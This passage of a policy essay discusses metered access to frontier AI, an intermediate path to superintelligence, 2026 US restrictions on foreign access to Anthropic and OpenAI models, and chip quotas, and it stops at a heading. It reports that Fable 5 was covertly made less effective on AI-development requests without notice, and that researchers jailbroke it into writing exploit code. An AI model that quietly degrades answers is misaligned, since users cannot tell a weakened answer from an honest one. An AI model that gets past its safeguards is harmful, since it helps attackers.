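# Metered access to powerful AI for the rest of the world, and the intermediate path to superintelligence

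## What metered access and an intermediate path mean

Metered access means using an AI system as a service. The provider keeps the model on its own machines, counts what each customer uses, and can price that use, cap it or cut it off. Much of the world can use the strongest AI systems only this way, because a few companies in the United States and China build them, and the leading American ones sell the use of their models without handing over copies. An intermediate path is a proposed course between halting AI and racing to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AI capability would rise in agreed steps, under checks. Such a path would probably keep the strongest systems in a few guarded data centres for years, so everyone else could use them only through metered access.

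### Training a model, running it and holding it

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its output for a given input. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, the compute used for notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

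Inference means running a finished model to get answers or work from it. One answer takes little compute, but the model must run again for every question, so a service with millions of users needs large data centres long after training has ended. A country that wants its clinics and schools to use AI needs inference, but it needs training only if it wants a model of its own.

A model's weights are a file that people can copy. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer, retrain it to remove a safety feature, or pass it on. Developers of open-weight models accept this and put the weights online for anyone to download. When a developer offers a model as a service instead, customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they don't receive the weights.

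*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the theory behind selling the use of a model while keeping its weights, and compared the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Until then, AI developers had mostly debated what to publish and what to hold back, and the results were poor. OpenAI at first released only small versions of its GPT-2 model, expecting them to be less useful for producing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either could not generate text or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. Shevlane concluded that no level of disclosure limits users to beneficial uses. With GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights and let approved customers send text to the model through an application programming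 interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another.

According to Shevlane, structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction are meant to stop customers from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building their own version. This second set never fully works, because a customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, copies part of the original's ability without access to its weights. Capping the number of queries slows it down.

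Shevlane also addressed the objection that all this concentrates power in the hands of developers. Shevlane replied that a free download lets people use a technology but gives them no power over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This reply works reasonably well inside one country, but it does little for users abroad, who have no vote in the government that regulates the provider.

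### What the meter counts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a future in which intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. AI use is usually metered by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens, a lower rate for input it has recently processed and stored, and a higher rate for output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds a fee each time the model calls a tool such as web search.

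The price also depends on how soon a job must finish and where it is processed. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list takes 30% off some jobs that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight. It adds 10% for processing in a chosen region, which a government would pay to have its data handled under a particular jurisdiction.

Providers can also meter access by requests, money or chip-hours, which measure time on rented hardware regardless of what the customer runs on it. The unit affects what a long-term promise of access is worth. A grant fixed in dollars buys more tokens as prices fall. The value of a grant fixed in tokens depends on the model, which the provider may choose. With chip-hours, the recipient chooses the model but has to find one to run.

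Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can do much more than send a bill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for that company's most capable generally available model for technical work, shows most of the range:

- **Checking identity.** Security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programmes that loosen the limits on their fields. Anthropic also held its Mythos 5 model back for selected users, with plans for a wider "trusted access program", while it sold Fable 5 generally.
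- **Refusing or downgrading.** The service automatically sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models.
- **Logging.** Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. Some customers can get zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither.

Providers can also limit a customer's requests per minute or per day, or withdraw the service. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in the cut-off of June 2026, before Anthropic restored it. For a health ministry, the logging may be as much of a problem as the risk of withdrawal, because a foreign company would hold a month of questions from the ministry's staff.

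### What a million users would cost

Suppose that one million people in a hypothetical country each make 20 requests a day, and that each request uses 2,000 tokens for the question and answer together. They would use 40 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, this would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 per person per year.

AI companies charge more for output than for input, so estimating the current price of a request also requires assuming a split, here 1,500 tokens in and 500 out. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so the request costs 1.2 cents for input and 2 cents for output, or 3.2 cents in total. At the cheap end, OpenAI charges 10 cents and 50 cents per million for its small GPT-6 Luna model, so the same request costs 0.04 cents.

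| Price used | Average per million tokens | One million people, per day | Per person, per year | Per person, per year, after a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $5.00 | $200,000 | $73.00 | $5.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | $8,000 | $2.92 | $0.22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $16.00 | $640,000 | $233.60 | $17.97 |

For a country of 50 million people with the same habits, Fable 5.2 would cost about $11.7 billion a year and Luna about $146 million.

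The last column applies an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

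By Roodman and Bye's figures, the cost of achieving a given test score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches that score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A full year at the faster rate would cut the Fable bill to about $3 a person, while a year at the slower rate would cut it to about $50. They warn that test scores are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

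More important for a country planning its budget, the estimate holds the models' ability fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running frontier models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers build larger models that do more work per answer. A ministry can therefore expect a much smaller bill next year if it is content with today's ability, but it may save nothing if it insists on the best available model. Twenty short questions a day is also light use. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for engineering jobs that run for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate AI agents, and one such job could quickly use up a person's 40,000 daily tokens. A low price doesn't guarantee supply either. Gizmodo pointed out that when demand exceeds the available chips, providers must either charge more or leave some customers unserved.

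### Who has the frontier

In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capability index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Google was close behind, and its Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on one test of business workflows in Anthropic's own comparison. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduced a March 2026 ranking by human votes whose top tier held four American companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) followed by two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek. China trails the United States by more in hardware than in scores. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

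Countries without a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, have one way to avoid metered access: waiting for open models to match today's frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. The lag may not stay that short, since Stanford HAI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing.

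### Chips, service or income

Governments and companies that want to spread AI more widely can provide resources, give access to a service, or pay out income. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes this division and calls any deliberate effort of these kinds "benefit sharing".

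Resources include chips, data, training for engineers and knowledge of how to build models. In a summary of the same name, Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest that states could pool compute as they pool money for particle physics at CERN. Resources give the most help to a country that wants to build its own AI, so they also do the most to spread dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues count downloadable models as a form of access. In terms of who controls use, however, model weights belong with chips, because a country that has both can run the model without anyone's permission.

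Sharing access can mean lower prices in poorer countries, subsidies, or export finance. Clare and colleagues think sharing access is relatively tractable, though it needs safeguards against misuse. Income could instead be shared through companies that pledge profits above some threshold, or through a global fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. Recipients can spend the money as they like, but such schemes are hard to set up and give them little say in how the technology develops.

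Dennis and colleagues also raise the possibility that none of this is necessary because markets will spread AI anyway. The cost example gives this some support, because most governments can afford a small model at under $3 a person a year. The support is weaker for frontier models, where a provider or its government may refuse a customer who can pay.

### Between racing and halting

Racing is the default when each developer or country expects its rivals to press on. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a simple example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose a country believes that there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, rushing too looks sensible, since it lowers the risk from 60% to 50%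 and the winner shapes what follows. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and an agreement would be much harder to sustain.

The percentages are invented, and a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway, as Carlsmith concedes. But the example shows why inspection is such a large part of proposals for slowing down. Each side needs good reason to believe that the other has held back.

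Halting means stopping further advances until developers can proceed safely. Some versions, such as the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would keep current, safe applications in use. Carlsmith worries that a halt alone may be hard to sustain for decades and may leave no provision for the safety research that the delay was supposed to allow. Delay would also mean more deaths if safe superintelligence would save lives. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. On those figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from uncontrolled AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for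 decades. Much depends on how fast safety research would progress during the delay, which no one can predict with much confidence.

An intermediate path restrains AI development but lets it advance in steps. Developers must meet a safety standard before they start on each new level of capability. Between steps, a capability ceiling sets an agreed limit on how capable any AI may be. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, recommends such a path in *AI 2040*, in which a US–China agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

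Such a path changes the position of every country outside the agreement. In a race, these countries can usually wait a year or so and download something close to what the leaders had. A ceiling is hard to enforce once a model's weights are public, because anyone could retrain the model beyond the limit and nobody can recall the file. The parties would therefore have strong reason to keep models near the ceiling inside monitored data centres, and other countries could wait as long as the agreement lasts to download them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* pairs such data centres with a promise that people everywhere may use the AIs inside them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also calls for frontier access to stay open to many parties within and across countries, to guard against extreme concentrations of power. The promise would have to hold for a decade or more, and whoever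 controls the data centres could break it at any time. Dennis and colleagues list that kind of leverage, which they class as coercion, among the main hazards of benefit sharing.

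## How the United States controlled foreign access to frontier models in 2026

At the start of 2026, American AI companies chose their own customers. By October, the US government had barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, pressed OpenAI to hold back one of its own, and kept British officials from testing new models before release. It used one formal order, several requests it called voluntary, and an unpublished framework.

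The order against Anthropic is well documented because the company published dated statements about it. Much of the rest of this account comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners only | Anthropic |
| June 2 | President Trump orders a voluntary system of early government access to new models | The White House |
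| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switches both off | Anthropic; an unnamed US official confirmed who sent the order |
| Late June | The White House asks OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | An unnamed source; OpenAI's chief executive, in a memo that the press reported |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the ban | Anthropic and the Commerce Secretary |
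| July | Officials start to approve the companies' partner lists | Two unnamed sources; the White House disputes it |
| August 4 | Officials brief selected companies on a private framework | Three unnamed sources |
| September 24 | Reporters reveal a request to withhold new models from British testers | Unnamed US and British officials |
| October 11 | Reporters reveal that British testers have regained access | Press reports |

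### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

The controls grew out of one model's skill at hacking. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times.

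Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to search their own systems for flaws before attackers got hold of a similar model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the later price of Fable 5.2.

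Foreign governments got very little access at this stage. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

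OpenAI chose a looser arrangement. In April it was releasing a security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In May it launched Daybreak, a programme to help organisations find and fix flaws in their software. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described three tiers of access, starting with the ordinary GPT-5.5, and judged the programme more open than Anthropic's but still carefully restricted. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for users such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

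By May 5 the White House had opposed an Anthropic plan to let more organisations use Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). On June 2, Anthropic nevertheless announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It said the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

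Anthropic chose the new members by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate a scarce resource, but it would rank a small country's water company low, however much that country depended on it. Anthropic also offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but the EU lost that access within days.

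### Fable 5 and its hidden limits

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model with Mythos-level hacking skill to everyone. For Fable 5, it accepted less precise safeguards. The model's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, blocked a good deal of harmless security work along with the dangerous kind.

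Users could see most of these limits. They got a notice when a classifier diverted their requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, including requests that looked like distillation, according to an Anthropic explanation quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

Anthropic gave no such notice for requests about building highly capable AI, such as designing a system to train a large model. Instead, it deliberately made Fable 5 less effective, using methods that included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Researchers and developers objected sharply, and Anthropic changed the practice. The company apologised on June 11, writes Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility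 War*. On the same day, it recorded a change to its "frontier LLM development safeguards" in the *System Card* (2026), the models' technical document.

Ferren describes the targets as users whom Anthropic suspected of trying to replicate its technology. *Behold Mythos!* gives a broader account, which suggests that an engineer with no plan to copy Fable could also have received worse help. Either way, the episode exposed a weakness of metered access unrelated to governments. Customers can tell when a provider cuts off the service, but they have much more difficulty telling a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

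### The June 12 directive

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Some later accounts date the order or the shutdown to June 13, but Anthropic's statement is dated June 12.

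The department used export controls, the rules under which a company needs a licence to supply certain goods or technology to foreigners. These rules suit shipped goods, which have a known buyer and destination, but are much harder to apply to a website with hundreds of millions of users. The order applied by nationality, so it barred a Canadian working in Texas but allowed an American working in Berlin. A provider usually knows where a request comes from, but location does not establish nationality. Many requests also reach the model through another company's software, so one account may carry questions from thousands of people whom Anthropic has never dealt with.

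Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for the worldwide shutdown: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have stopped foreigners inside the United States. Checking passports might have worked eventually, but Anthropic had no time to set that up. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

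A ban on foreigners was therefore also a ban on American customers, which gave both the company and the government a strong reason to end it quickly. A future ban may not affect Americans in the same way. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. Once providers have such controls, a government can cut off only foreigners, with much less harm to its own economy, and can keep the ban in place for longer.

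### The reasons for the ban

The Commerce Department cited national security authorities but, according to Anthropic, its letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. In a fuller account on June 30, Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

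Anthropic argued that this was a poor reason to withdraw a product. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and every model could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

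There may have been other reasons for the decision. Ferren, for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that two developments reportedly drove it: people could bypass the safeguards on public models in limited cases, and unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted ones. Unauthorised access would be more serious, and Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique don't address it. The government and Anthropic were also already in court. Chatham House calls the ban the latest step in a dispute that began when the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk, before June. None of this establishes why the Commerce Department acted when it did, and its officials never published their evidence.

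### How the ban ended

The government began by allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26. In a letter quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, 19 days after the shutdown began.

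Under the terms Lutnick set out, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to help work out standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026: *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Lutnick also wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

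Anthropic went further in its own list of commitments, promising government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and a "significant" amount of compute for joint testing and research. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but caused more false alarms during routine programming.

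Neither list contained anything for foreign customers. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its international partners. Fable 5 also returned with tighter usage limits, at least for a while. Subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7, after which they had to buy credits.

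### How allies responded

The ban came just before a meeting of the G7, the group of large advanced economies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly warned the other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. The summit also included attempts to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House expected talk of this scheme to increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between the countries in it and everyone else.

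On July 2, after the controls had ended, Axios was still reporting that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. President Trump told the outlet, "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot." The European Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and that in the meantime it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

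None of these governments broke with Washington. The EU and several European states had joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals, the week before. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American AI where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from such a policy, but the remark fits what the EU was doing.

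The ban continued to influence planning after it ended. In August, a University of Surrey white paper argued that Britain should rethink the use of foreign AI in its critical infrastructure. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the press release for the paper, gives two reasons. The US government had shown that it could withdraw a model by decree, and both attackers and defenders of computer networks were coming to depend on frontier AI. A network that relies on a foreign model for its defence is exposed as soon as someone switches that model off, and attackers may have a different model.

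### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partner list

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied and at first offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners. In a memo obtained by The Information and quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so the request was not simply a reaction to it.

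This time there was no export order and no rule about nationality. CNN (2026) noted that the request to OpenAI came from the White House, whereas the Commerce Department had imposed the Anthropic ban. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the government had a right to recall dangerous AI models but that its approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

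In July the White House appeared to take over deciding who received access. CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, a story The Next Web relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One of CNBC's sources connected the change to Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for information about software flaws. A White House official denied that the government would "provide approvals for AI releases" and said participation was voluntary.

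These accounts can be reconciled, because a company may be legally free to ignore the government's advice about its partners and still be afraid to do so. The Commerce Department had just taken two of Anthropic's products off the market with a letter that arrived on a Friday evening, so the company had good reason to treat a request from the same administration as an instruction.

Being on the list became valuable because partners could use the most advanced models before their public release. But The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* that even American companies found the scheme hard to understand. Foreign applicants were worse off, since nobody outside the process could say whether they were eligible.

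### The unpublished framework

The formal basis for these controls was to be a framework that President Trump ordered on June 2. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a voluntary process for developers and the government to examine how new models would affect cybersecurity. The government could get access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly said 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. Officials would classify the method for measuring a model's hacking ability, so outsiders could not know what the threshold was.

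*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, stresses that the US government would see a covered model before any other trusted partner. Even allies that were trusted partners would therefore always learn about a new capability after Washington did.

On August 4, officials briefed companies on the finished framework at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said officials did not plan to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and the companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The public did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government might qualify. The EU declined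 to comment, and the UK did not respond.

Keeping the tests themselves secret can reasonably be defended, because attackers could use a published hacking threshold to choose which models to go after, and developers could use it to design models that land just under it. Secrecy about the rules for becoming a partner is much harder to justify. Semafor reported concern that companies that had missed the briefing might decline to join a voluntary process they knew nothing about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

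The framework was still private on September 10, according to CBS News. It was still private on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the British had found out that the White House could stop such sharing in practice.

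### British testers lose access and regain it

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the leading labs had voluntarily let it test models before release. The British government has put £360 million into the institute, whereas its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute had examined Mythos in April and had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

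In September, Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1. The announcement said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times story cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Politico reported on September 24 that the decision had not been Anthropic's alone. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior administration official defended the request to Politico and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, both anonymously. The American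 official said that US systems should be secure before the companies shared a model with partners, adding that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

That last claim is hard to check. The British institute had worked on Mythos Preview and Fable 5 earlier in the year, which fits the stated policy only if American testers had gone first each time. They may have, but if so, the institute's earlier waits were too short for anyone to notice.

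On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher (2026) relays the story in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* and describes the September request as an order. Britain regained access through diplomacy, helped by a well-funded laboratory and a close alliance with the United States, but most countries have neither. No published agreement prevents the White House from making the same request about the next model.

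### The security case for restriction

Officials explained little of their case in public, but much of it follows from Anthropic's own statements. The company believes that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, a universal jailbreak could give any Fable customer something close to Mythos, and a government that waited for proof of harm would act too late.

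This is a good argument for testing safeguards thoroughly before a release, but a weaker one for sorting customers by nationality, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Anthropic replied that its 30-day logs help it catch attacks, whoever is behind them. As far as anyone outside government knows, the ban was also based on a jailbreak that revealed nothing weaker models could not.

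Theft is a separate danger. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, restrictions on customers do not address the worst case, because a spy who has copied the weights does not need an account. Limiting a model to a few partners does help against thieves who would use a partner's access instead, because there are fewer accounts to steal. But this is a reason to choose partners with good security, as Anthropic says it does, and some of those partners will be foreign.

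Foreign developers might also copy Fable by distillation. Ferren opposes the June ban but accepts that the United States should try to stop Chinese companies from doing this, and would combine that with stricter enforcement of chip controls. Keeping models from Canada or the EU does much less to prevent distillation by China, unless Chinese developers work through accounts there, which is possible. The restrictions also did not preserve a large lead. Ferren cites estimates that China's best models were three to eight months behind. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which equalled or beat both Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web.

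The restrictions could still give defenders time to repair software while few attackers have comparable tools. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. A delay of some months is valuable only if defenders use it, so it would achieve almost nothing if the restrictions also kept the tools from them.

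### What restriction costs

For this reason Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have the tools, even if some malicious users get them too. Supporters of restriction can answer that a list of American partners protects foreigners as well, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, customers in every country receive the repair. They can also cite Anthropic's account that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws such models find, and argue that more searchers would add to the backlog.

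These replies have some force for widely used products, but much less for software that only its owner is likely to examine, such as the control system of a particular power grid or the internal software of a tax office. Mythos can also write repairs, so defenders without it lack its help with the repair bottleneck too. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced security tools. It took a step towards providing them on October 6, when it opened a larger verification programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

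The 19-day shutdown probably did limited harm to defenders because they still had Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other capable models. A lasting preference for American partners would harm foreign defenders more, particularly if each new model is much better than the last. Chatham House says that shutting out foreign safety institutes also weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. In the British case, the United States also risked losing the findings of a testing body far better funded than its own.

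The controls also damage trust in American AI. Foreign buyers will hesitate to build on a service that the US government may withdraw without warning or that the developer may quietly weaken, and Ferren fears that they will turn to Chinese systems. David Sacks, a Trump ally and former White House AI adviser, made a similar complaint in July, warning that other countries "won't play by our rules" if the United States slows itself down.

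So far the evidence of lost trust is mostly speeches and plans. The EU kept asking for Mythos after the ban, and Britain lobbied to regain access. Supporters of restriction could reasonably conclude that allies will complain but stay, because nothing else is as good. But a government can't replace its suppliers in a few months, so allies' behaviour in 2026 is weak evidence of what they will do by 2030. Downloadable Chinese models give them a partial alternative in the meantime.

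Some of this damage was avoidable, whatever the merits of the security case. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent and fair legal process. An ally might still have to wait for a new model under such a process, but it would know the conditions for access and could prepare for a refusal.

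## Chip quotas by country and what replaced them

In January 2025, seventeen months before it barred foreigners from Fable 5, the US government tried to ration AI by limiting how many advanced chips each country could buy. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, is the most detailed official attempt so far to divide AI among countries. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

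No country ever reached its quota, so nobody knows how well the system would have worked. But its drafters had to decide who would get how much, in what unit and on what conditions, and anyone who wants to allocate AI internationally must make the same decisions.

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed or tightened that requirement by country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists 18 favoured partners, including Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies located and headquartered there could buy as many chips as they liked. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members, leaving out countries such as Poland, Portugal and Greece.

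At the other extreme, officials would normally refuse a licence for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of these countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The embargo list was drawn up to keep weapons out of wars and away from hostile governments, but applying it to AI chips would also have denied those chips to some of the world's poorest people.

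The other countries, roughly 150 of them, fell in between and got quotas. Officials would normally approve exports until a country reached its quota for 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse them. A government could get up to double the quota by giving Washington assurances about export controls, clean energy and the security of the technology.

A buyer's nationality mattered as well as its location. The German subsidiary of a Chinese company counted as Chinese, so it could not escape the restrictions by operating in a favoured country.

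### How many chips the cap allowed

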